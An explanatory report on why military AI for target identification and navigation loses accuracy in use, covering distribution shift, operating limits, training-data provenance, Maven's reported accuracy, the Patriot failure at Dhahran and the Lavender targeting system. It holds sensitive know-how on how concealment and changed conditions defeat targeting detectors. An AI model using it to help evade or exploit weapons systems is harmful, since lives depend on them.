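# Model drift, data provenance and operating limits in military AI for target identification and autonomous navigation

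## What these systems do and why a tested system can stop working

Armed forces use machine learning, software that derives its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules, to identify possible targets and steer vehicles. Target identification software finds, labels or ranks possible targets for a person to decide on. Autonomous navigation guides a drone, ground vehicle or vessel without a human pilot, and often without satellite positioning, which an opponent can jam. The number of people using the main American targeting platform grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

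Before a system of this kind goes into service, testers measure its performance, for example as the share of vehicles it finds. People then rely on that figure, but it can stop being accurate even if nobody changes the software.

### How a detector learns

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "truck" or "tank". A detector draws a box around each object it finds and assigns the box a class. Both learn from thousands of images that people have labelled. The model is in effect a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in the pixels and computes a score for every class. A loss function measures how far those scores are from the human label. The training program adjusts the parameters to make the loss slightly smaller, and repeats this over the whole set of images many times.

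During training, a model learns whatever patterns in the pixels reduce the loss, relevant or not. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, illustrates this with a story about a US Army tank classifier. The Army supposedly photographed a forest without tanks in the early morning and the same forest with tanks at noon, and the classifier learned to tell trees with shadows from trees without. The chapter gives no source for the story, so it is safest to read it as a parable.

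Developers guard against such accidents by setting aside some of the labelled images and testing the trained model on them. In the textbook's terms, training lowers the average loss over the training examples (the "empirical risk") in the hope of lowering the average loss over everything the model could encounter (the "risk"). Held-out images give a fair estimate of the risk only if they come from the same population as the images the model will encounter in use. If all the forest photographs with tanks were taken at noon, the held-out ones were too, and the model gets an excellent but misleading test score. *Adaptability of Computer Vision at the Tactical Edge* (Moore, 2023) points out that battlefield environments and objects change quickly, which can confuse a deployed model.

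### What a navigation system estimates

A navigation system estimates the vehicle's position, speed, direction and tilt, and the location of obstacles in its way. Some of these estimates rely on cameras. Chowdhury and Cleland-Huang, who study small drones, list reconstructing three-dimensional scenes, estimating motion and manoeuvring around objects among the tasks of computer vision, and warn that computer vision faults can lead to a crash.

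Satellite signals give a vehicle regular fixes on its position. Without them, the software has to estimate position by adding up the vehicle's movements, measured by motion sensors and by changes between camera frames, and the errors accumulate. If the speed estimate is off by 0.1 metres per second in a constant direction, the vehicle will be 360 metres from its calculated position after an hour. This growing error is called position drift, and it occurs even when every component works as it did in testing.

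Model drift is a decline in an unchanged model's performance that occurs when the data it receives in use come to differ from its training and test data. It is distinct from position drift, but the same vehicle can have both. For example, a camera-based model trained on images of green summer fields may match landmarks poorly over snow, causing position drift to grow faster than tests indicated.

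### The Maven Smart System

Large targeting platforms combine many models. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to label drone footage automatically. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir replaced it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the wider programme, which produces target-recognition models, from the Maven Smart System, the platform where people see and use those models' output.

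The platform's basic function is data fusion, which puts many feeds on one map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone imagery and mark possible targets with yellow boxes. In the same interface, a user can check the label, select the target, compare the available weapons by time, distance and fuel, and order the strike.

These systems also include large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and reply in ordinary prose. They process uploaded documents and answer analysts' questions. A former Maven technology chief cited by CSIS said they can also process thousands of detections and identify patterns over time. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can have the system generate target lists by type and rank them by strategic importance. Palantir says that the software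 makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

The layering matters to an evaluator because a vision model's incorrect detection can become a line in a summary or an entry on a ranked list, and the person reading it may no longer see how uncertain the original detection was.

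Officials mostly talk about Maven's speed. The Pentagon's chief AI officer credited it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, Harper reported. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched one from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. CSIS infers that the platform can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour, but establishing that would require a count of how many objects were labelled correctly, not just figures for staffing and tempo.

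### Precision, recall, confidence and calibration

Such a count depends on ground truth, meaning what an object or place really was, established independently of the system. An evaluator can use it to calculate precision, the share of the system's alerts that are correct, and recall, the share of real targets that the system finds. A detector that flags every vehicle on the road has perfect recall but very poor precision. If it flags only the clearest tank in a column of twenty, its precision is perfect, but its recall is low because it misses the other nineteen.

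A model gives each detection a confidence score, usually a percentage. Operators set a threshold and see only the detections above it. Raising the threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall, so a buyer can learn little from a precision figure without the recall figure.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about nine in ten detections scored at 90% are correct. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a very poorly calibrated targeting algorithm, which was right 25% of the time at a confidence of 90%.

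Precision, recall and calibration all describe a model together with a particular set of data. If the data change, any of them can change.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Statisticians write x for the input (here, the image), y for the label, and p for the probability of each. The textbook chapter and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review of safety methods, both classify shifts by which of these probabilities changes.

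In covariate shift, the distribution of input images, p(x), changes, while the right label for any given image, p(y|x), stays the same. A tank at night is still a tank, but a model trained on daylight pictures now receives dark ones with little contrast. NRTK's *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision*, the documentation of a toolkit that simulates such conditions, lists many other causes, including haze, glare, dirt on the lens, video compression errors and a viewing angle absent from the training data. Hodge and colleagues add faults in the platform, such as a worn sensor mounting that lets the camera vibrate, and gaps in the original sample where data were too expensive or too dangerous to collect. Those gaps are hard to close in war because an army can seldom photograph its opponent's equipment freely.

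In label shift, the frequency of each class, p(y), changes, while the appearance of each class, p(x|y), stays the same. For example, an army might withdraw its armour from a district, leaving mostly farm trucks and buses on the roads. Hodge and colleagues also count the arrival of a new class as label shift. A vehicle type that entered service after training is not in the model's fixed list of classes, so the model will either assign it to one of those classes or miss it.

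Concept shift occurs when the distribution of inputs, p(x), stays the same but the probability of a label given an input, p(y|x), changes. If an army captures thirty enemy tanks and starts using them, the tanks look the same in images, but "enemy vehicle" is no longer the correct label. The same shift can happen when a building's use changes. Klare notes that the school in Minab, Iran, that a US missile hit on 28 February 2026 had once been part of a military base. In that case the outdated information was in intelligence maps, and no one has established that a trained model was also out of date.

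Concept shift is the hardest to notice from the data alone. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme case, in which every "cat" becomes a "dog" overnight but the photographs stay the same. Nothing in the photographs would reveal the change, so detecting it would require fresh ground truth.

Most real changes are slower, and several happen at the same time. Lenses wear, vehicles get new paint, opponents learn what draws attention and adapt, and a model that nobody updates gradually becomes less accurate.

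### A worked example: the same detector and a different mix of vehicles

Label shift can make a system useless even when every vehicle on the screen looks normal. For example, a detector might find 90% of military vehicles and wrongly flag 5% of all other vehicles. It surveys 10,000 vehicles when 1 in 10 is military, then another 10,000 after most of the military vehicles have left and only 1 in 100 is military.

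| | 1 in 10 is military | 1 in 100 is military |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 1,000 | 100 |
| Other vehicles | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Correct alerts (90% of military) | 900 | 90 |
| False alerts (5% of others) | 450 | 495 |
| All alerts | 1,350 | 585 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 67% | 15% |

Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, has fallen because military vehicles now make up a smaller share of the vehicles observed. Precision equals rb / (rb + f(1 − b)), where r is recall, f is the false-alarm rate and b is the military share of vehicles observed. The model, its recall and its false-alarm rate are unchanged, but the fall in b has raised the share of alerts that are wrong from one in three to more than five in six.

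An operator would have trouble noticing this because the number of alerts falls by more than half, which looks like a quieter district and a system that is working well. If the system's confidence scores were well calibrated for the old mix of vehicles, a vehicle scored at 90% is now military only about 45% of the time, because the odds that any given vehicle is military have dropped elevenfold. To get precision back to 67%, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to below 0.5%.

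The textbook chapter sets out a partial remedy, which uses the alert rate to estimate the mix of vehicles. In the later period 5.85% of vehicles trigger an alert, and solving 0.90b + 0.05(1 − b) = 0.0585 gives b = 0.01, the true share. The developers can then reweight the model to match. But the method assumes that each class still looks as it did in testing and that no new class has appeared. If haze arrives in the same week as the withdrawal, the 90% and 5% rates no longer hold, and the equation will still give a value for b, but it will be wrong.

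### What drift, operating limits and provenance have in common

The test in this example was sound, but the evaluator tested the system where one vehicle in ten was military, and the commander relied on the result where one in a hundred was. Model drift occurs when a difference like this between test conditions and conditions of use develops over time. Operating limits state the conditions in which a system has been shown to work, so they show where the difference begins. Data provenance is the record of where data came from, who collected, labelled and changed them, and when. Evaluators need this record to measure the difference. An evaluator who does not know that one in ten vehicles in the test set was military cannot tell that the 67% figure no longer applies.

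A model's operating conditions can differ from its training data because of a change in place as well as the passage of time. Shabibi (2026) writes in *Maven's dawn* that developers first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. A good score on that footage is evidence of how well the models work in Somalia, but it would be weak evidence of how well they work in Iranian cities eight years later, whatever further training they have had.

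Safety engineers call the stated conditions an operational design domain. Hodge and colleagues hold that safety guarantees lapse outside this domain, and they warn that a system can also fail inside it. Their example is a traffic-sign reader built for Europe. Chinese signs are outside its domain, but the model may also have failed to learn a rare European sign because only a few training images showed it. The military equivalent would be an uncommon vehicle type that is on the approved list but hardly appears in the training data.

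*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, argues that conflict makes it hard to collect data that match those used in development, so commanders cannot always expect a system to perform in the field as it did in tests. It also argues that some failures will be both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. It seems right that not every failure can be anticipated, but the study seems too pessimistic about many of them. For example, anyone who knew the old mix of vehicles and had heard of the withdrawal could have predicted the fall from 67% to 15% with simple arithmetic.

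### A thin public record

Outsiders can rarely tell how wide the gap is in systems now in service, because most test results for military AI are classified or unpublished. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes "minimal transparency" even about which systems the Pentagon is adopting and how effective and safe they are. According to Shabibi, the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's algorithms aided remains classified. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) found it difficult, without privileged access, to establish which technologies a system contains or what part it played in a particular use of force.

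Older test reports have also become harder to find. In summer 2026 the Pentagon withdrew from public view 25 years of annual reports by its operational test office, which cover weapons of all kinds. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* quotes its stated reason, that adversaries could use AI to assemble scattered unclassified details into profiles of American vulnerabilities. The worry is not absurd, but the watchdog group POGO pointed out that the law requires the office to give Congress an unclassified report every year. POGO found that on 17 August the files were still on the Pentagon's website, though the links to them were gone, and posted its own links. Apart from such reports, outside evaluators depend on officials' remarks, journalists' sources and civilian research on similar models, and none of these is enough to establish whether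 a particular system is fit for a particular place.

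## Stating the conditions in which a system may be used

To write operating limits, an author lists the conditions that affect performance, gives each one a range that the tests support, and states each range in terms an operator can check during a mission.

That last step takes some thought because developers and operators measure different things. A developer may know that a detector misses more vehicles when the contrast between vehicle and background falls below a certain value. An operator cannot measure contrast but can look up the time of sunset and read the visibility in a weather report, so the author has to convert the contrast limit into limits on time of day and visibility. The table gives such limits for an imaginary detector that finds armoured vehicles from a drone.

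| Condition | Range that the tests support | What the operator checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Desert and dry farmland, no snow | Live picture |
| Light | Sun at least 10° above the horizon | Sunrise and sunset tables |
| Visibility | At least 5 km, no rain | Latest weather report |
| Viewing distance | 1 to 3 km | Range reading on the display |
| Camera | One listed model, clean lens | Inspection before take-off, live picture |
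| Target | Five listed vehicle types, undamaged and mostly in view | List of types, live picture |
| Age | Twelve months from the last test | Date on the sheet |

"Good weather" would be useless as an entry, since two people could look out of the same window and disagree about it.

The limit on viewing distance is in effect a limit on the vehicle's size in the image. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, Vice Admiral Whitworth, speaking as director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which oversees part of Maven, compared satellite images with the view of an airport passport camera. A traveller's face fills about 80% of the camera's view, while the objects that NGA looks for fill about 0.02% of a satellite image. In an image of 4,000 by 4,000 pixels, such an object would occupy a patch about 57 pixels across.

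A drone can be within the limits in every row of the table and still face a combination of conditions that nobody tested. If the testers flew in haze at noon and in clear air at dusk, they did not test haze at dusk. Seven conditions with three settings each make 2,187 combinations, far more than anyone will fly, and each one needs enough trials to produce a reliable score. The table's author therefore has to list the combinations that were tested, or at least the most difficult ones.

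NGA could include such a table in its "model card", a short description of a model and its performance. According to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*, the agency uses a standard model card and accredits AI models against formal criteria. By the time of that report, it had accredited two models, one of them from Maven.

### The operational design domain

Safety engineers call such stated conditions an "operational design domain", a term that comes from driverless cars. A company might restrict its cars to mapped streets in one city, below a certain speed and without snow. Hodge and colleagues define the domain by describing both the environment and the system itself. The system is easy to overlook. If a maintenance crew fits a different camera to a drone, the drone is outside its domain even if its environment has not changed.

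A model may cover less than the domain its designers intended, as with the rare European road sign. More images can fix that kind of gap, but Hodge and colleagues point out that training can also leave gaps where the data were adequate. An evaluator should therefore ask for separate lists of the intended and tested conditions, and the operating limits should include only the tested ones.

### Standard and extended operating conditions

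In the 1990s, researchers in automatic target recognition, the older name for software that identifies military objects in sensor data, drew a related distinction. The distinction became widely known through MSTAR, an American programme that collected radar images of military vehicles and released many of them as a benchmark.

Under standard operating conditions, the test images closely resemble the training images. In the usual MSTAR experiment, the model trains on images taken with the radar pointing 17° below horizontal and is tested on the same types of vehicle at 15°. Extended operating conditions involve larger changes, such as a radar angle of 30°, or a tank that carries different equipment, has its turret turned or is partly hidden. Researchers report a separate score for each condition so that a high score on easy images cannot make up for a low one on hard images.

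"Standard" here means similar to the training data, so conditions that are common in war can still be non-standard. Snow and wrecked tanks were common on the battlefield when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, told The Wire China that the project's algorithms could not recognise objects in snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so analysts could not use them to assess damage.

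### What Maven's average hides

In 2024 Bloomberg published Pentagon figures on how well Maven recognised objects. According to Military Times' account of them, Maven was right about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%, but Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* adds that the analysts worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and that Maven's training data came mostly from deserts. Developers have since retrained or replaced these models, but the figures still show how little an overall average reveals about performance in particular conditions.

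If the 60% covers all conditions and accuracy in bad conditions was exactly 30%, then accuracy in good conditions depends on the share of test images that showed bad conditions. The published figures don't include that share.

| Bad conditions as a share of the test | Accuracy in good conditions | Accuracy over the whole test | Accuracy in a winter with 80% bad conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67.5% | 60% | 37.5% |
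| 50% | 90% | 60% | 42% |

Both detectors average 60%, but in clear weather one is mediocre and the other is better than the human average. In a bad winter neither comes close to 60%. Commanders and anyone comparing the software with people need separate figures for each kind of weather. The human figure of 84% is also an average, and analysts presumably do worse in fog too. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team had struggled to judge its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the comparison.

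Average accuracy figures from Maven's first deployments appear to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report of about 80% accuracy one week into combat trials. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that the early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. Both could be true, because an official could call either recall or precision "accuracy". A detector that finds 80 of 100 objects and raises 100 false alarms has a recall of 80% and a precision of 44%.

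Later figures are broken down by place. Manson said in 2026 that models that had become good enough in the desert scored 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30% and rose again after retraining, though she did not say how far. She also reported that accuracy in recognising ships was still lower than anyone would want, despite an enormous collection of images.

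There seems to be no newer public figure to compare with the 60%. CSIS reports that Maven's performance has, by all accounts, improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but it gives no accuracy rate. When The Cipher Brief asked Whitworth about progress with AI, he gave a figure for speed, saying that the delay in processing images had improved by 80% in a year.

### The Patriot at Dhahran

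The operating limits for the Patriot air defence missile lacked a number, and that omission contributed to one of the worst American losses of the 1991 Gulf War. The Patriot ran on ordinary software with no machine learning. Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), reconstructed the failure in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

The Patriot's designers built it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. They expected it to move often and to run for only a few hours at each site. In Saudi Arabia and Israel, the batteries stayed in one place and faced Scud missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound. It was therefore clear, even without radar data, that the Patriot was operating outside its design conditions in target type, target speed and running time.

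Running time mattered because the system's timing error grew the longer it ran. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, as a whole number. To predict where a missile would be next, it converted the count to seconds by multiplying by one tenth. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer could keep only 24 bits of it. This caused an error of about a ten-millionth of a second per count. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, the error had reached a third of a second.

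The radar used the predicted position to set a "range gate", the region of sky in which it would look for the missile again. It ignored everything outside the gate. A timing error moved the gate away from the target, and moved it farther when the target was faster.

| Hours of continuous running | Error in time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
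| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours. At 100 hours the shift was five times as large.

The Army had the data to calculate the 20-hour limit in time. Israeli commanders attached recorders to their Patriots, and on 11 February the American office responsible for the system received their finding that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. American commanders had decided against using recorders because they feared that the devices might shut the system down. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so anyone who knew that tracking failed at 50% could have calculated the limit from the Israeli figure. GAO found that officials did not use the Israeli data to do so. They did correct the software and released the new version on 16 February.

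On 21 February the office warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but it did not specify how long that meant. Officials presumed that no one would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets, so they saw no need for more detailed guidance. Four days later, the battery protecting the air base at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when it failed to track an incoming Scud. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers the day before the corrected software arrived.

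Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. "Restart at least every eight hours" would have been a proper operating limit because a crew could have checked it with a wristwatch. A crew expecting an attack might still have delayed the restart, but it would have known the risk.

Such an instruction also needs testing, because a restart can itself cause a failure. *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview with Manson, includes a case from Afghanistan in 2001. US troops were calling in an air strike when the battery in their targeting device ran out. When the device came back on, its coordinates had reset to its own position, and the weapon hit the troops.

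### Narrow limits and broad limits

A narrow limit is easy to check and to defend. If testers have flown only over desert, "desert only" claims no more than they know. But armies may have to fight outside the conditions they tested in. Had the Army kept strictly to a desert limit, it could not have used Maven's models to help Ukraine in 2022. Once the early technical problems were solved, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to help it pass the Ukrainians as many as 267 possible targets in a day, according to Kraus. That figure doesn't show how many were correct, but it explains why commanders resist limits that would stop them from using a system where they need it. People who have to break a limit every week may also stop reading it.

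A broad limit such as "all weather, day and night" is convenient, but it leaves open which conditions the system can handle. On the scale engineers use for driverless cars, a vehicle that can drive itself with no restriction on where or when is at level 5, the highest. Approving a detector for all conditions amounts to a similar claim, usually with much less testing. When snow starts to fall, the operator gets no warning because the system is still officially within its limits.

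The harm an error would do also affects how much uncertainty a commander will accept. Manson told Hendrix that US planners would tolerate more errors at sea, where a miss hits water, than in a city, where it hits civilians. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses how this might work in a Pacific war. Commanders would mark out a box of sea, give civilian ships time to leave, and treat whatever remained as hostile. The algorithms would then only have to detect that something was there, not identify it.

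This limit narrowly restricts where the system may be used, which allows a very loose limit on recognition. It depends on the civilians having left, which no test of the model can establish. A fishing boat with a broken radio would look like any other detection, and Manson points out that a force would also have to avoid hitting its own vessels. The limit would need its own observable conditions, such as the hours since the warning and the time of the last independent search of the box.

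Narrow limits seem better on balance than broad ones, provided that commanders can exceed them openly. An author can state the tested range with its score, then a wider range with a lower score and stricter human checks. Any use beyond that can be left to a named commander who records the decision. If the system then fails, investigators can see that someone took a risk and why, whereas under a broad limit there would be no record of the risk.

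The drawback of such limits is that developers have to extend them quickly when the fighting moves. In Ukraine, they gathered new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and retrained the models on them. Manson told The Wire China that this took time, and that such delays matter most in the opening days of a war.

### Concealment and enemy behaviour

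Stated operating conditions can specify snow by its depth and fog by visibility in metres, but concealment has no comparable unit. Testers can record how much of a vehicle a net or tree covers because they put the vehicle there. An operator observing enemy territory cannot do this for a successfully concealed vehicle, because the operator does not know it is there.

The number of detections does not help either. Suppose a detector finds 90% of vehicles in the open and 30% of concealed ones. An operator would expect 45 detections from 50 vehicles in the open and also from 150 concealed vehicles, so the screen would look the same for an enemy force three times the size.

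Military targets are also normally concealed. Whitworth described NGA's work as looking for things that other countries are deliberately hiding. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because they are all camouflaged. He considers it effective in massive offensives, where targets are in the open. That is a sensible operating limit from someone who uses the technology, but it depends on the enemy's choices, which can change overnight.

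Opponents, unlike the weather, react to a detector. Soldiers who notice which vehicles get hit will change how they park, move and cover the rest, even if they don't know how the model works. A limit such as "vehicles in the open" may therefore be accurate when written but describe almost no vehicles a month later. Opponents who learn the limits also know which conditions to seek out, so an army has reason to keep the limits secret, even from people who could usefully check them.

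The operating limits can list the kinds of cover used in testing and the detector's recall for each, and note that the testers' own side arranged the cover. They can forbid anyone to treat a lack of detections as evidence that an area is empty. They can also make approval depend on whether analysts observe signs of change, such as ground patrols repeatedly finding vehicles that the detector missed.

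## Tracing where the training data came from

Suppose a detector's stated operating limits are "desert and dry farmland, no snow". An evaluator needs the provenance record to confirm this, because nobody can tell from a model's millions of parameters which images it was trained on.

### What a usable record holds

The table shows a record for a single training image of the imaginary armoured-vehicle detector from the previous section.

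| Entry | Example | What an evaluator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Daylight camera, model and serial number, 30° below horizontal, 1.8 km away | Whether the drones in service have a similar camera and view |
| Place | Test range, grid reference | How much of the set shows one piece of ground |
| Date and time | 14 May 2025, 09:40 | Season and height of the sun |
| Collector | Name of the unit | Whom to ask about the image |
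| Labeller | Staff number, training received | Whether one person's habits shaped a whole class |
| Label and definition | "Tank", as defined in version 3 of the labelling guide | Whether the word means what the operators think it means |
| Edits | Cropped on 2 June, name of the editor | Whether the model saw what the camera saw |
| Licence | Government property, military use allowed | Whether the army may retrain on it or show it to an auditor |
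| Hash | A string of 64 characters | Whether the file has changed since |

The hash is a code that a program computes from the contents of a file, so changing a single pixel of an image produces a different code. But a person who can replace the image may be able to replace the hash too. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, therefore recommends two further protections. Whoever changes the data signs the change with a digital key, and the organisation keeps its records in a ledger where people can add entries but not rewrite old ones. A cropped image gets its own entry. Before each training run, the developer verifies the database's certificate and, if the check fails, stops the run and audits the whole database.

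The advice is voluntary. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the American civilian cybersecurity agency's announcement of 22 May, only encourages defence contractors and owners of national security systems to review it. The agencies wrote it for AI of every kind. They ask for complete metadata on how people collected the data, but armies must work out for themselves that for a drone image this includes the viewing angle.

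### What each check can miss

A reviewer would normally begin by checking the hashes. A match shows that the file has not changed since the hash was computed, so an image that was already mislabeled will pass. A signature identifies who vouched for the data, but that person may have been wrong. The NSA guidance acknowledges a similar limit for "content credentials", which are signed metadata attached to a picture or video. They help to trace its origin and edits but do not establish whether the content is true.

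The reviewer can then compare the entries with the picture. Long shadows in an image dated noon in June suggest that somebody set the camera's clock to the wrong time zone. This comparison catches careless errors but not a false entry that looks plausible.

Duplicates matter because a model can score well on a test image by having memorised a near-copy during training. Developers can easily create them by accident in radar data. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, points out that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are almost identical, so splitting a collection at random puts near-copies in both the training and test sets. Software can search for such pairs, but it may miss images of two different vehicles on the same patch of grass.

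Probably the most useful check is to count the images of each vehicle type under each recorded condition. The count may reveal that nobody photographed a certain launcher from a steep angle. Shaya measured the effect such a gap can have, using radar images of 40 vehicle types. The network trained on 30 of the types at two angles, including the test angle, and on the other ten only at an angle 45° from it. It recognised those ten in 9% of cases, compared with 22% when all 40 types lacked training images at the test angle. It assigned about nine in ten of their images to one of the 30 types it had trained on at that angle, so an operator would have received the name of a known vehicle and no sign that training images were missing. Shaya proposes comparing each new image's angle with the nearest angle on record for every candidate type, and passing the image to an analyst if the difference is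 large. This can be done without a better model, as long as somebody recorded the angles.

A second labeller can relabel a sample without seeing the first person's answers. Disagreements reveal slips and unclear cases, but if both people follow the same bad definition, they will agree on the wrong label. Programs can also look for statistically unusual images, though they may discard genuine images of rare vehicles. According to the guidance, subtle tampering can look valid to human reviewers.

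### Learning the background instead of the vehicle

MSTAR, the American radar benchmark, could have passed all these checks and still caused problems for its users. Its images show ten types of military vehicle on flat grassland. Modern networks correctly classify the vehicle type in about 99% of the standard test images.

Shaya covered the vehicles by blacking out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128-pixel image, leaving a frame of grass 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames still named the right vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Researchers had known of the effect for two decades. Shaya lists earlier work in which a network trained on background alone exceeded 40% accuracy, and in which removing the background from the test images cut a classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%, close to the 27% it scored when the vehicle was masked.

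The 73% shows that the grass contains enough information to identify most vehicles, but not how much an ordinary network relies on the grass when it can also see the vehicle. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured that reliance in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among cooperating players. They treated the vehicle, its radar shadow and the surrounding ground as the players, blanked out every combination of the three, and averaged each region's effect on the score for the correct class. Across eight networks, the ground's share of the credit ranged from 27% to 50%. The network at 50%, where the vehicle's share was only 27%, also had the highest test accuracy, so a buyer who chose by test score would have picked the network that relied most on the ground.

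The grass around a tank can help a network identify it. Li and colleagues found that the brightness of the vehicle relative to the ground differs between vehicle types but is nearly the same in the training and test images of each type. They suggest that the height, density and moisture of the vegetation affect the radar return. When they randomised the brightness ratio, the networks relied less on the ground, though the large ones could still use its texture. Shaya notes that the details of the collection that might settle the explanation are not public, so nobody outside the original project can take it much further. A reviewer would have needed to know which vehicle stood on which patch of ground and on which day, so a record that said "grassland" for every image would not have helped.

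A newer public collection, ATRNet-STAR, covers 40 civilian vehicle types in five scenes, and Shaya ran the same controls on it.

| Accuracy (%) | Whole image | Vehicle covered | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 | 10 |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 2.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 2.5 |

The 63.3% may be partly due to near-copies of training images in the test set, since the official split for familiar scenes is random. In the last row, the network was trained on scenes of sandstone and bare soil and tested on factories, city streets and woodland. The background hurt its performance in that test, where it scored eight points higher when it was shown only the vehicle.

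Eight points is a small part of the loss, though. The network had scored 97% on new images from the training scenes, and the vehicle-only version fell almost as steeply, from 95% to 31%. Some ground remained visible around the vehicles, so the background's true share could be larger, but cutting out the scenery does not make a model ready for a new place. The controls are still worth requiring, because they take two extra training runs and would show an evaluator that a 99% score may not predict how well the model recognizes vehicles in other places.

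### Labels that encode a loose definition: Lavender

MSTAR's labels were at least clear, since a T-72 is a T-72. A label such as "militant" depends on where somebody draws the line.

+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation with the outlet Local Call, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. Human Rights Watch (2024) studied a presentation that an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave in February 2023 about a tool "for finding new terrorists", and believes that the tool was Lavender or shared its technology. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, in which developers give the algorithm some people labelled as militants and a far larger number with no label. The algorithm looks for features common in the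 labelled group, then rates everybody else by how closely they resemble that group. Since the data contain no confirmed civilians, the ratings depend heavily on whom the developers labelled as militants.

One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, in the training data. The source objected that these people communicate as civilians do, so a model trained on their records will flag more civilians. The features also had problems. A book by the unit's commander suggests raising the rating of someone who changes phones every few months or moves house often, but many people do both in a war.

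Lavender's best-known figure is its reported error rate of 10%. The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected and found it right in 90% of cases, and that the army then approved its sweeping use. At its peak Lavender marked 37,000 people, so a 10% error rate would mean 3,700 were marked wrongly.

The sample of 300 people was large enough to give a margin of error of three to four percentage points on the 90% figure. But the magazine describes the sample as a test of "affiliation with Hamas", and elsewhere treats the remaining 10% as people outside Hamas's military wing, although someone can be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to that wing. If the checkers counted 90 of every 100 people as affiliated, and 15 of those 90 were police officers or rescue workers, the error rate would be 10%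 when measured by affiliation and 25% when measured by membership of the military wing. If the checkers took their definition from the training labels, their check could not have detected a fault in that definition.

The 10% error rate also applied to only one threshold. According to a senior officer, the army lowered the rating required for an attack on days without enough targets, and when it defined an operative more broadly, the system began to identify civil defence staff and police as operatives. The error rate was probably higher on those days, but no published source gives a figure.

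The Israeli military rejects this account. It told the Guardian in a written reply that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and wrote that analysts must examine each target independently. But +972 Magazine's sources said they spent about 20 seconds on each junior suspect, enough to confirm that the target was a man.

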